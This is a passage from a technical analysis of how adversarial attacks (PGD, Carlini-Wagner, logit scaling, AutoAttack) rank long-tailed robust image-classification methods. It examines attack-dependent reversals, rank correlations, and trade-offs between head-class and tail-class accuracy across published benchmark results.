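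This suggests that re-scaling's 9.75-point gain would mostly disappear under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but Wu and colleagues don't report results for that attack on the re-scaled classifier.

Re-weighting needs a different explanation because it does not change the last layer after training. With Wu and colleagues' settings, each truck image counts about 40 times as much as each airplane image. They also combined re-weighting with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Training may then do little to raise the logits, in which case PGD would be weak for the same reason as before.

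Another of their experiments shows that the problem comes from re-weighting the loss that updates the network. Accuracy under PGD was 5.0 points above accuracy under AutoAttack when only that loss was re-weighted, and 1.1 points above when only the attack used in training was re-weighted.

### Carlini-Wagner results in the RoBal paper

One of the 15 variants, a cosine classifier with a margin, does have a Carlini-Wagner figure. It reappears in the paper's main comparison under the name HE, with identical accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows how many points it and RoBal-R, the version of RoBal tuned for robustness, gained over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT:

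| Method | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE | +2.43 | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| RoBal-R | +4.57 | +3.81 | +3.89 |

HE's lead under PGD disappears under Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, but RoBal keeps most of its lead. RoBal's gains under the two attacks were also similar at other imbalance ratios, ranging from 2.60 and 3.39 points respectively at a ratio of 10 to 5.11 and 5.56 at a ratio of 20. Judging by Wu and colleagues' own figures, RoBal's improvement is not an artefact of scaling.

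### The retest with a logit-scaling attack

Yue and colleagues also tested the components of RoBal with the logit-scaling attack from *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021). This attack is PGD with cross-entropy, except that it multiplies the logits by a number α before turning them into probabilities. It uses α only to find the perturbation and does not change the classifier under test.

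Hitaj and colleagues designed this attack for GAIRAT. On balanced CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had 53.76% accuracy under ordinary PGD. Running PGD for 200 steps with a small step size barely lowered that, but setting α = 10 lowered it to 43.89%. For plain adversarial training, α = 10 made the attack weaker, and accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. The gradient formula predicts both results if GAIRAT's logits are too small for PGD and those of the plain adversarially trained classifier are about right.

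Yue and colleagues' results for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10-LT fit this explanation. With a ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy was 21.23% under the logit-scaling attack, close to the 21.65% under Carlini-Wagner and about six points below the PGD figure. Carlini-Wagner's margin loss exposed nearly all of the false gain without requiring a choice of α.

They also added RoBal's cosine classifier to adversarial training with Balanced Softmax. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

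| Dataset and network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Logit scaling | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | +2.82 | −1.18 | −2.31 | −1.05 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet | +2.75 | −1.15 | −4.48 | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | −4.27 | −3.56 | −3.61 | −3.21 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet | −3.47 | −3.04 | −3.29 | −2.75 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, the cosine classifier raises accuracy under PGD but lowers it under the other three attacks. The drops under Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack differ by less than 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy falls under every attack, so a cosine classifier doesn't always produce a false gain. These changes may not be due to the cosine classifier alone, because the version that uses it also has an extra margin in its training loss.

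Yue and colleagues suggest that the cosine classifier shrinks gradients until they vanish. But PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so small gradients don't weaken it unless they round to zero. On the WideResNet, the cosine classifier's accuracy was 34.77% under PGD and 30.50% under the logit-scaling attack. If Yue and colleagues used α = 10, as Hitaj and colleagues did, enlarging the logits helped the attack, so the problem was probably that the original logits were too small rather than that the gradients vanished.

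The full RoBal also did worse in the retest than in its original paper. On a WideResNet, Yue and colleagues measured 36.42% accuracy under PGD and 32.48% under Carlini-Wagner, almost four points lower. In the original paper, RoBal-R was slightly more accurate under Carlini-Wagner than under PGD.

Part of the reason may be how each group chose the weights to test. Yue and colleagues chose the weights with the highest accuracy under PGD during training, which favours weights on which PGD happens to be weak. Wu and colleagues used the final weights. When Yue and colleagues tested final weights, the gap was only 0.15 points for the WideResNet but still 1.33 points for a ResNet-18.

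The logit-scaling attack is useful for diagnosis but can't replace AutoAttack. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested α from 0.1 to 100, and its own method still had higher accuracy under this attack than under AutoAttack.

Not every gap between Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack comes from scaling, either. MMA, a form of adversarial training that tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, had 29.59% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 25.91% under AutoAttack in Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-LT. For an MMA classifier trained on balanced data, Yu and colleagues found 48.66% accuracy under the margin loss, 47.05% under their rescaled cross-entropy and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Correcting the scale removed less than a fifth of the gap between the margin loss and AutoAttack.

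## Whether Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack rank long-tailed methods differently

Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack both expose false gains from logit scaling, but they don't always rank methods in the same order. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 training set-ups with both attacks on three benchmarks and found similar rankings. Most of the differences in order were between set-ups that were less than a point apart under Carlini-Wagner and used different base methods.

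### The 17 set-ups

Two of the set-ups are RoBal and Balanced Softmax (BSL). The other 15 are PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP, each alone and with each of the four add-ons (UDR, DAFA, RobustLT and CGRm). Every classifier is a WideResNet, and the tail is the 80% of classes with the fewest training images.

Zhao and colleagues don't give the settings of their Carlini-Wagner attack. Much of their experiment follows Zhang and colleagues, so they probably used the same fixed-budget version, with 20 steps of 2/255.

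These are the results on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, in percent. CW stands for Carlini-Wagner and AA for AutoAttack.

| Set-up | CW, all | AA, all | Drop | CW, tail | AA, tail | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 35.52 | 32.29 | 3.23 | 27.82 | 24.53 | 3.29 |
| BSL | 32.62 | 29.64 | 2.98 | 25.76 | 22.59 | 3.17 |
| PGD-AT | 31.18 | 28.90 | 2.28 | 17.95 | 15.48 | 2.47 |
| PGD-AT + UDR | 28.93 | 26.95 | 1.98 | 15.89 | 13.80 | 2.09 |
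| PGD-AT + DAFA | 31.14 | 28.73 | 2.41 | 20.97 | 18.64 | 2.33 |
| PGD-AT + RobustLT | 32.70 | 29.97 | 2.73 | 20.51 | 17.75 | 2.76 |
| PGD-AT + CGRm | 35.91 | 33.01 | 2.90 | 28.04 | 25.09 | 2.95 |
| TRADES | 31.81 | 30.78 | 1.03 | 18.39 | 17.29 | 1.10 |
| TRADES + UDR | 30.92 | 29.54 | 1.38 | 17.54 | 16.15 | 1.39 |
| TRADES + DAFA | 33.01 | 31.22 | 1.79 | 22.45 | 20.66 | 1.79 |
| TRADES + RobustLT | 32.69 | 31.22 | 1.47 | 19.98 | 18.44 | 1.54 |
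| TRADES + CGRm | 34.69 | 32.24 | 2.45 | 24.99 | 22.65 | 2.34 |
| AWP | 30.15 | 29.15 | 1.00 | 15.81 | 14.78 | 1.03 |
| AWP + UDR | 32.35 | 29.92 | 2.43 | 19.05 | 16.41 | 2.64 |
| AWP + DAFA | 35.37 | 32.99 | 2.38 | 25.14 | 22.76 | 2.38 |
| AWP + RobustLT | 37.11 | 35.01 | 2.10 | 28.38 | 24.70 | 3.68 |
| AWP + CGRm | 40.35 | 37.37 | 2.98 | 33.32 | 30.55 | 2.77 |

Zhao and colleagues' PGD results aren't a safe third column for this table, because they probably come from different weights.

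### No constant correction

All-class and tail-class accuracy were lower under AutoAttack for every set-up on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10-LT, the all-class drop ranged from 1.00 point for AWP to 3.23 for RoBal and averaged 2.2.

Subtracting that average from a Carlini-Wagner score gives a poor estimate of the AutoAttack score. The estimate is 27.9% for AWP, which scored 29.15%, and 33.3% for RoBal, which scored 32.29%. A percentage correction fails too, because the drop relative to accuracy under Carlini-Wagner was 3.2% for TRADES and 9.1% for BSL.

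A separate correction for each method wouldn't carry over between benchmarks either. RoBal had the largest drop of the 17 methods on CIFAR-10-LT, but its drops on CIFAR-100-LT (1.43 points) and TinyImageNet-LT (0.92 points) each tied for third smallest.

Two of the AWP results look wrong. Head-class accuracy for AWP + RobustLT, calculated from the CIFAR-10-LT figures, is 72.03% under Carlini-Wagner and 76.25% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can miss errors that Carlini-Wagner finds, but a net 84 missed errors among 2,000 head-class images is hard to believe. A misprint in one of the tail-class figures would explain the gap, and so would running the two attacks on different model weights.

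The other is AWP + DAFA on TinyImageNet-LT, which drops by 4.87 points, while no other set-up on that dataset drops by more than 2.09. DAFA itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the drop was only 1.21 points when DAFA was added to PGD-AT and 0.92 when it was added to TRADES. Adding DAFA to AWP appears to gain 4.06 points under Carlini-Wagner, but it gains 0.44 under AutoAttack.

### Reversals in all-class accuracy

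The unequal drops change the order of some methods. The table gives the first method's lead over the second, in percentage points, for three of these reversals:

| Benchmark | Methods | CW, all | AA, all | CW, tail | AA, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | BSL over TRADES | +0.81 | −1.14 | +7.37 | +5.30 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | TRADES + CGRm over TRADES + RobustLT | +0.15 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.40 |
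| TinyImageNet-LT | TRADES + CGRm over TRADES + RobustLT | +0.09 | −0.14 | +1.31 | +1.01 |

In all three cases the leader in all-class accuracy changes and the leader in tail-class accuracy stays the same.

These small reversals change how many all-class wins a paper can claim. CGRm is compared with the base method alone and with the three other add-ons in nine combinations of base method and benchmark. It has the highest all-class accuracy in eight of the nine under Carlini-Wagner but in only six under AutoAttack, and the highest tail-class accuracy in all nine under both attacks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a few all-class results slightly favour a competitor, citing CIFAR-100-LT with TRADES as an example.

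The reversal between BSL and TRADES is easier to understand after splitting the drop into head and tail classes. All figures are in percent, and the head-class figures are recovered from the published averages:

| Method | Head, CW | Head, AA | Drop | Tail, CW | Tail, AA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL | 60.06 | 57.84 | 2.22 | 25.76 | 22.59 | 3.17 |
| TRADES | 85.49 | 84.74 | 0.75 | 18.39 | 17.29 | 1.10 |

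BSL loses more accuracy than TRADES in both groups. Its all-class drop is 1.95 points larger, and the tail classes account for 1.66 of those points because they make up 80% of the test images.

Under Carlini-Wagner, BSL classifies about 590 more tail-class images correctly than TRADES and about 509 fewer head-class images, so it is 81 images ahead overall out of 10,000. Under AutoAttack, its tail-class lead falls to 424 images and its head-class deficit rises to 538, so it is 114 behind overall. The all-class result is a small difference between two large ones, so a modest change in either can reverse it. BSL's tail-class lead is far too large for the change of attack to reverse.

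### Rank correlation between the attacks

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the difference between a set-up's two ranks and n is the number of set-ups,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

A ρ of 1 means identical order, and −1 means exactly opposite order. For all-class accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, Σd² is 37.5. This counts the tie between TRADES + DAFA and TRADES + RobustLT under AutoAttack as a shared rank. With n = 17, ρ = 1 − 225/4896, or about 0.95. For tail-class accuracy, Σd² is 16 and ρ is about 0.98.

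The same calculation for the other benchmarks, with the number of reversed pairs out of a possible 136, gives:

| Benchmark | Classes | Range of drops (points) | Rank correlation | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | All | 1.00 to 3.23 | 0.95 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Tail | 1.03 to 3.68 | 0.98 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | All | 1.38 to 2.42 | 0.97 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Tail | 1.04 to 2.27 | 0.98 | 5 |
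| TinyImageNet-LT | All | 0.66 to 4.87 | 0.80 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | Tail | 0.73 to 4.19 | 0.85 | 14 |

The low correlations on TinyImageNet-LT come almost entirely from the suspect AWP + DAFA result, which ranks third in all-class accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and fourteenth under AutoAttack. Excluding it raises the correlations to 0.96 for all classes and 0.98 for the tail, and reduces the reversed pairs to 7 and 4, respectively.

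On CIFAR-10-LT, tail-class rankings are more stable than all-class rankings, mainly because the set-ups differ more in tail-class accuracy. Under Carlini-Wagner, tail-class accuracies span 17.5 points and all-class accuracies span 11.4. Switching to AutoAttack lowers both by similar amounts.

A correlation of 0.95 is also weak evidence that the two attacks rank close competitors alike. It is high partly because some set-ups are far better than others, and any reasonable attack would rank AWP + CGRm above PGD-AT + UDR. Among the ten set-ups with all-class accuracies between 30% and 33.1% under Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10-LT, the correlation is only 0.78.

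The size of the lead is a better guide to whether two methods will keep their order. On CIFAR-10-LT, the largest Carlini-Wagner lead in all-class accuracy that AutoAttack reversed was 1.03 points, for PGD-AT over AWP. Of the 28 pairs separated by 1.03 points or less, ten changed order and one became a tie. On the other two benchmarks, leaving out AWP + DAFA on TinyImageNet-LT, the largest reversed lead was 0.57 points. A two-point lead under Carlini-Wagner will therefore probably hold under AutoAttack, but a half-point lead may not. Such small leads may also reflect chance variation between training runs.

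### The effect of the base method

Most of the reversals are between set-ups with different base methods. Each of the three benchmarks has 30 pairs that share a base, such as TRADES + DAFA and TRADES + UDR. Only 3 of these 90 pairs change order in all-class accuracy, compared with 32 of the other 318 pairs.

Two of those three reversals are the ones between CGRm and RobustLT, and the third is between PGD-AT and PGD-AT + DAFA on TinyImageNet-LT. PGD-AT + DAFA scores 0.25 points lower than PGD-AT under Carlini-Wagner but 0.18 points higher under AutoAttack, so DAFA looks slightly harmful or slightly helpful depending on the attack.

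Switching from Carlini-Wagner to AutoAttack lowers all-class accuracy less for set-ups based on TRADES than for those based on PGD-AT. This holds in all 15 comparisons between the two on the same benchmark with the same add-on, or none. The difference ranges from 0.11 to 1.26 points.

The choice of attack also changes which of the two base methods scores higher on TinyImageNet-LT. PGD-AT leads TRADES by 0.57 points under Carlini-Wagner but trails it by 0.17 points under AutoAttack.

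The choice of attack therefore matters more when comparing unrelated methods than when testing whether an add-on improves a particular base method. For example, a paper that compares a new TRADES-based method with BSL under Carlini-Wagner alone could understate how well the new method does against BSL.

### Evidence from other studies

Wu and colleagues' results from 2021 contain the same kind of reversal. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 Long-Tailed IR=50 (test)*, an online table of published results, lists their figures for an imbalance ratio of 50, and Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 long-tailed IR=10 (test)* does so for a ratio of 10. Accuracy is in percent:

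| Imbalance ratio | Method | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Drop from CW to AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Plain adversarial training | 29.30 | 30.31 | 28.15 | 2.16 |
| 50 | TRADES | 30.20 | 29.58 | 28.94 | 0.64 |
| 50 | RoBal | 34.24 | 34.58 | 32.70 | 1.88 |
| 10 | Plain adversarial training | 37.11 | 38.31 | 35.51 | 2.80 |
| 10 | TRADES | 39.15 | 38.41 | 37.33 | 1.08 |
| 10 | RoBal | 40.22 | 40.91 | 38.90 | 2.01 |

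At a ratio of 50, plain adversarial training beats TRADES by 0.73 points under Carlini-Wagner but trails it by 0.79 under AutoAttack. At a ratio of 10, TRADES leads under both attacks, by 0.10 points under Carlini-Wagner and 1.82 under AutoAttack. Switching to AutoAttack shifts the gap in TRADES's favor by 1.52 points at ratio 50 and 1.72 at ratio 10, compared with 1.25 in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10-LT results. Two groups found similar shifts five years apart, so the pattern probably isn't an accident of one training run.

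TRADES is ahead at both imbalance ratios under PGD and AutoAttack. Under Carlini-Wagner, it is not ahead at a ratio of 50, even though Carlini-Wagner is usually more informative than PGD, the other attack that takes little compute.

MMA is a more extreme example from the same 2021 study. It matched TRADES almost exactly under Carlini-Wagner but trailed it by about three points under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with and without RobustLT under both attacks, using the standard version of AutoAttack. TRADES is not among the six. These are their all-class results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, averaged over three randomly generated versions of the dataset:

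| Base method | Without RobustLT (%) | With RobustLT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 26.15 | 27.49 | 1.34 |
| AWP | 27.50 | 27.59 | 0.09 |
| RoBal | 28.92 | 31.03 | 2.11 |
| REAT | 27.11 | 29.98 | 2.87 |
| AT-BSL | 34.57 | 37.49 | 2.92 |
| TAET | 27.88 | 29.64 | 1.76 |

RobustLT reportedly improves robustness consistently under both Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. This fits the finding that an add-on and its base method rarely swap ranks when the attack changes.

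In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding RobustLT also changes accuracy in the same direction under both attacks for all nine combinations of base method and benchmark, but the change is not always a gain. On CIFAR-100-LT, adding RobustLT to PGD-AT lowers all-class accuracy by 0.64 points under Carlini-Wagner and by 0.51 under AutoAttack. The two groups also disagree about how much RobustLT helps AWP on CIFAR-10-LT. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.09 points and Zhao and colleagues report 5.86, a much larger discrepancy than any produced by the choice of attack.

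Yue and colleagues also ran both attacks, with the same 20-step Carlini-Wagner settings as Zhang and colleagues. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation on Tiny-ImageNet LT* lists four of their results:

| Method | PGD (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop from CW to AA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL with augmentation | 16.94 | 14.26 | 12.73 | 1.53 |
| AT-BSL | 15.34 | 13.35 | 11.83 | 1.52 |
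| Plain adversarial training | 14.52 | 12.65 | 11.37 | 1.28 |
| RoBal | 10.98 | 10.18 | 8.98 | 1.20 |

The order is the same under all three attacks. The drops differ by only 0.33 points, while neighbouring methods are 0.70 to 2.47 points apart under Carlini-Wagner, so AutoAttack was unlikely to change the ranking.

### Explanations for the unequal drops

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why some set-ups lose more than others. Published results allow a partial test of some possible causes.

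In Wu and colleagues' results, cross-entropy appears to find errors in plain adversarially trained networks that Carlini-Wagner's margin loss misses. At an imbalance ratio of 50, plain adversarial training had 29.30% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 30.31% under Carlini-Wagner. For TRADES, Carlini-Wagner gave the lower accuracy. AutoAttack includes a cross-entropy attack, so it has more room to lower accuracy below the Carlini-Wagner result for plain adversarial training than for TRADES.

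If the figures come from the same weights, replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy produces 1.01 points of the 2.16-point drop, and 1.20 of the 2.80 points at a ratio of 10. FAB and Square can't account for the rest, because Wu and colleagues left them out of their AutoAttack runs.

This explanation may not apply to other benchmarks. In Yue and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet-LT, plain adversarial training has higher accuracy under PGD than under Carlini-Wagner, but still loses 1.28 points under AutoAttack. A cross-entropy attack could be weaker on average and still fool the classifier on images where Carlini-Wagner fails, but only per-image results would show this.

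Uniformly rescaling the logits barely affects Carlini-Wagner, so it can't explain much of the gap. RoBal's cosine classifier might still make the margin loss harder to optimise in some other way, which would fit its 3.23-point drop in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10-LT results. But RoBal drops less than plain adversarial training on their other two benchmarks and at both ratios in Wu and colleagues' results, so a cosine classifier alone is not enough to cause a large drop.

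Carlini-Wagner follows only the strongest rival class, while AutoAttack also tries nine target classes. If following only the strongest rival mainly overestimates head-class accuracy, accuracy should drop more from Carlini-Wagner to AutoAttack for head classes than for tail classes.

The evidence for this is mixed. On CIFAR-10-LT, the drop in points is larger for head classes in only 3 of the 17 set-ups. On the other two benchmarks it is larger in 32 of 34, but head classes start with higher accuracy and so can lose more points. On CIFAR-100-LT, averaged over the 17 set-ups, the drop is 9.8% of head-class accuracy and 8.3% of tail-class accuracy, which is at most weak support. A direct test would run the margin loss against each of the nine targets on the same weights, with everything else unchanged.

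The penalty in TRADES may make the loss change more smoothly around each image, so that 20 steps find most of the errors a longer search would find. This would explain why TRADES has the smaller drop in all 15 comparisons with PGD-AT, but it is a conjecture. If the conjecture is right, running Carlini-Wagner for 100 steps with several restarts should lower the accuracy of PGD-AT more than that of TRADES.

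AutoAttack records how many images the model still classifies correctly after each of its four attacks. Publishing those counts for BSL and TRADES would show how much of BSL's larger drop occurs during the cross-entropy attack and how much occurs after the targeted attacks begin.

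## Why all-class and tail-class accuracy can rank methods differently

The ranking of Zhao and colleagues' 17 set-ups changes more with the classes scored than with the attack used. On CIFAR-10-LT under AutoAttack, 16 of the 136 pairs of set-ups switch order between all-class and tail-class accuracy. Replacing Carlini-Wagner with AutoAttack switches the order of only 10 pairs in all-class accuracy. All-class and tail-class rankings usually disagree because a method raises accuracy on rare classes but lowers it on common ones, which can raise or lower the all-class average.

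### When a gain in the tail lowers the average

Suppose a change in training adds t points to tail-class accuracy and takes h points from head-class accuracy. All-class accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it changes by

w_tail · t − w_head · h

It falls when

h / t > w_tail / w_head

If the test set is balanced and the tail is 80% of the classes, the right-hand side is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The tail then has four times as many test images as the head, so a one-point gain in tail accuracy offsets a four-point loss in head accuracy.

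Adding DAFA to PGD-AT goes just past this limit. These are the results on CIFAR-10-LT under AutoAttack, with head-class accuracy recovered from the other two figures:

| Classes | PGD-AT (%) | PGD-AT + DAFA (%) | Change (points) | Change (test images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail (eight) | 15.48 | 18.64 | +3.16 | +253 |
| Head (two) | 82.58 | 69.09 | −13.49 | −270 |
| All | 28.90 | 28.73 | −0.17 | −17 |

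The ratio h / t is 13.49 / 3.16, or about 4.3. DAFA raises tail-class accuracy by a fifth and lowers accuracy on the two head classes by 13 points, so average accuracy barely changes.

TRADES + DAFA and TRADES + RobustLT both have 31.22% all-class accuracy, but tail-class accuracy is 20.66% with DAFA and 18.44% with RobustLT. RobustLT leads by 8.88 points on the head classes, exactly four times its 2.22-point deficit on the tail, so the two differences cancel in all-class accuracy.

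### How the cut-off moves the limit

The limit of 4 applies only to the 80% rule. With a narrower tail, the rare classes have less weight in the average, so a smaller loss on the other classes is enough to cancel their gain. *TAET* uses two cut-offs for CIFAR-10-LT.

| Tail on CIFAR-10-LT | Where it appears | Limit for h / t |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight classes | Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | 4 |
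| Last five classes | *TAET*, table of tail-class results | 1 |
| Last three classes | *TAET*, opening figure | 0.43 |
| Last class | Cho and colleagues | 0.11 |

Here h is the average loss over all the classes outside the tail, including medium-sized ones. If a method gains 10 points on the last three classes, all-class accuracy falls when the other seven lose more than 4.3 points on average.

The tail cut-off can also decide whether the two scores disagree. For example, a hypothetical method might add 10 points to the accuracy of each of the last three classes, subtract 7 from each of the five before them and leave the first two unchanged. All-class accuracy then falls by 0.5 points. Tail-class accuracy rises by 10 points if the tail is the last three classes, so the scores disagree, but it falls by 0.6 points if the tail is the last eight, so they agree.

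An unbalanced test set also changes the limit. The 4,084-image test set that *TAET* almost certainly used has 1,774 images in the first two classes and 2,310 in the last eight. With an eight-class tail, a method can therefore lose only about 1.3 head-class points for each tail-class point it gains before the share of images classified correctly falls, compared with 4 points if the classes were equal in size. A method that loses two head-class points for each tail-class point would raise balanced robustness but lower the share of images classified correctly.

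### Published reversals

The results of Zhao and colleagues allow 36 comparisons between a base method and the same method with an add-on. In six of them, the add-on raises tail-class accuracy under AutoAttack but lowers all-class accuracy. The opposite never happens. All changes are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Change in method | All | Tail | Head | h / t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | PGD-AT, adding DAFA | −0.17 | +3.16 | −13.49 | 4.3 |
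| CIFAR-100-LT | PGD-AT, adding DAFA | −0.66 | +0.55 | −5.50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | PGD-AT, adding RobustLT | −0.51 | +0.01 | −2.59 | Over 100 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | PGD-AT, adding CGRm | −0.17 | +1.50 | −6.85 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | TRADES, adding DAFA | −0.37 | +0.87 | −5.33 | 6.1 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | TRADES, adding DAFA | −0.58 | +0.16 | −3.54 | 22 |

Not all six matter equally. RobustLT's tail-class gain on CIFAR-100-LT comes from a single test image, so the result is better described as a loss in head-class accuracy with no change in tail-class accuracy. CGRm's gain of 1.50 points reflects a real difference in the classifier's behavior.

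On CIFAR-100-LT, whether an add-on improves PGD-AT can depend on which accuracy is used. Plain PGD-AT has higher all-class accuracy (17.42%) than PGD-AT with any of the four add-ons, so someone choosing by that score would use none of them. But tail-class accuracy rises from 15.53% for plain PGD-AT to 16.08% with DAFA and 17.03% with CGRm.

An add-on to a training method can also favour head classes. CFA sets each class's training budget according to its current robust accuracy, so classes that are already robust get larger budgets. In Zhao and colleagues' 20-step PGD tests on CIFAR-10-LT with a ResNet, adding CFA to TRADES raised all-class accuracy from 30.13% to 30.45% but lowered tail-class accuracy from 16.66% to 16.41%. Adding CFA to AWP raised both.

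Zhang and colleagues report reversals between complete methods, again with an eight-class tail and 20-step PGD. These are their results for CIFAR-10-LT, with head-class accuracy recovered:

| Imbalance ratio | Method | All (%) | Tail (%) | Head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | RoBal | 29.01 | 18.45 | 71.25 |
| 100 | TAET | 27.79 | 20.28 | 57.83 |
| 10 | AWP | 36.78 | 26.08 | 79.58 |
| 10 | REAT | 36.57 | 27.57 | 72.57 |

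RoBal leads TAET by 1.22 points on average and by 13.42 points on the two head classes, but trails it by 1.83 points on the tail.

With RobustLT added at a ratio of 100, REAT and TAET have almost the same average accuracy, at 30.58% and 30.56%, but their tail-class accuracies are 21.17% and 24.45%. The average alone would give someone who cares about rare classes no reason to prefer TAET.

The disagreements get larger when the tail contains few classes. In Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-10-LT results at peak accuracy under PGD, AT-BSL leads RoBal by 0.54 points over all classes but trails it by 11.1 points on trucks, the only class they count as tail. AT-BSL leads overall because it is ahead by an average of 1.8 points on the other nine classes.

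On CIFAR-100-LT, where their tail is the last ten classes, the average is no guide to the tail:

| Method | All classes, PGD (%) | Last ten classes, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 21.85 | 8.5 |
| MART | 19.90 | 7.7 |
| RoBal | 19.67 | 8.0 |
| TRADES | 19.05 | 7.3 |
| REAT | 18.22 | 11.4 |
| AT-BSL | 18.04 | 12.4 |
| PGD-AT | 17.31 | 7.7 |

MART is a form of adversarial training that weights each image by the model's confidence. AT-BSL ranks sixth on average but first on the tail, and REAT ranks fifth on average but second on the tail. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1. Cho and colleagues conclude that the high robustness of earlier long-tailed methods comes mainly from the head classes. Their figures for AT-BSL and REAT on this benchmark don't fit that conclusion well, since both methods beat PGD-AT by more on the tail than on average.

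Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, report that two parts of one method rank differently on balanced robustness and tail-class accuracy. The first part keeps training perturbations close to the features typical of the image's class. The second pushes the last layer's weight vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the second part alone had higher balanced robustness under AutoAttack (21.80% against 19.40%), but the first part alone had higher tail-class accuracy (15.80% against 14.90%).

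This is weaker evidence than the other cases because the paper gives two AutoAttack figures for the complete method on this benchmark, 34.60% and 31.50%. Its overall accuracy also differs from its balanced robustness by several points, so the test set was probably not balanced.

### The CGRm ablation

CGRm's margin term is the clearest example of deliberately giving up some all-class accuracy to improve tail-class accuracy. This part of the loss pushes a class away from the classes it is mistaken for. Zhao and colleagues removed each part of CGRm in turn and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT under 20-step PGD. Without the margin term, all-class accuracy rose from 34.92% to 35.41%, and tail-class accuracy fell from 27.06% to 24.61%. They write that the term "trades a small average gain for substantial tail improvement".

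The same ablation shows how each of the other parts trades head-class for tail-class accuracy. The table gives the effect, in points, of adding each part to a version that already has the other three:

| Part of CGRm | All | Tail | Head | h / t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Softmax on unaltered images | +2.54 | +6.57 | −13.58 | 2.1 |
| Stronger penalty for weak classes when clean and attacked predictions differ | +0.45 | +2.10 | −6.15 | 2.9 |
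| More weight in the loss for weak classes | +0.14 | +2.02 | −7.38 | 3.7 |
| Margin term | −0.49 | +2.45 | −12.25 | 5.0 |

All four parts of CGRm lower accuracy on airplanes and automobiles and raise it on the other eight classes. Only the margin term exceeds the limit of 4, so it is the only part that looks harmful when judged by average accuracy. Someone who tuned CGRm by all-class accuracy would therefore drop the margin term and keep the extra weight for weak classes, even though the margin term improves tail-class accuracy slightly more.

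Removing the margin term produces the "small average gain" and raises head-class accuracy from 66.36% to 78.61%. It adds about 245 correct answers in the two head classes and loses about 196 in the other eight, so whether to keep the term depends on how much a user values correct answers in each group.

### Rank correlation between the two averages

For the 17 set-ups on CIFAR-10-LT under AutoAttack, the squared differences between all-class and tail-class ranks add up to 103.5, which gives a Spearman's rank correlation of 1 − 621/4896, or about 0.87. Two set-ups account for 74 of the 103.5. PGD-AT + DAFA ranks sixteenth by all-class accuracy and ninth by tail-class accuracy, and BSL ranks twelfth and seventh, respectively.

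The table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks and adds the correlation between head-class and tail-class accuracy:

| Benchmark | All against tail | Pairs reversed, all against tail | Head against tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 0.87 | 16 | −0.78 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 0.89 | 19 | 0.44 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 0.90 | 15 | −0.23 |

Much of the correlation near 0.9 follows from the definition, because under the 80% rule the tail-class average has four fifths of the weight in the all-class average. The last column is more informative, as it shows that on CIFAR-10-LT the set-ups that do best on the head classes tend to do worst on the tail. Plain AWP has the highest head-class accuracy of the 17 set-ups (86.63%) and the second-lowest tail-class accuracy (14.78%).

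On CIFAR-100-LT, head-class and tail-class accuracy tend to rise together. The imbalance is milder there, and the choice of base method matters more. For example, AWP beats PGD-AT on both groups.

Switching from all-class to tail-class accuracy can also reverse larger leads than switching attacks does. On CIFAR-10-LT, TRADES + RobustLT leads PGD-AT + DAFA by 2.49 points in all-class accuracy but trails it by 0.20 points in tail-class accuracy. The largest all-class lead reversed by switching from Carlini-Wagner to AutoAttack on that benchmark was 1.03 points.

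### How Balanced Softmax moves accuracy

Balanced Softmax shows where the exchange comes from. With τ = 1, we can rewrite its loss for an image of class y as

L = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^( z_i − z_y + log(n_i / n_y) ) )

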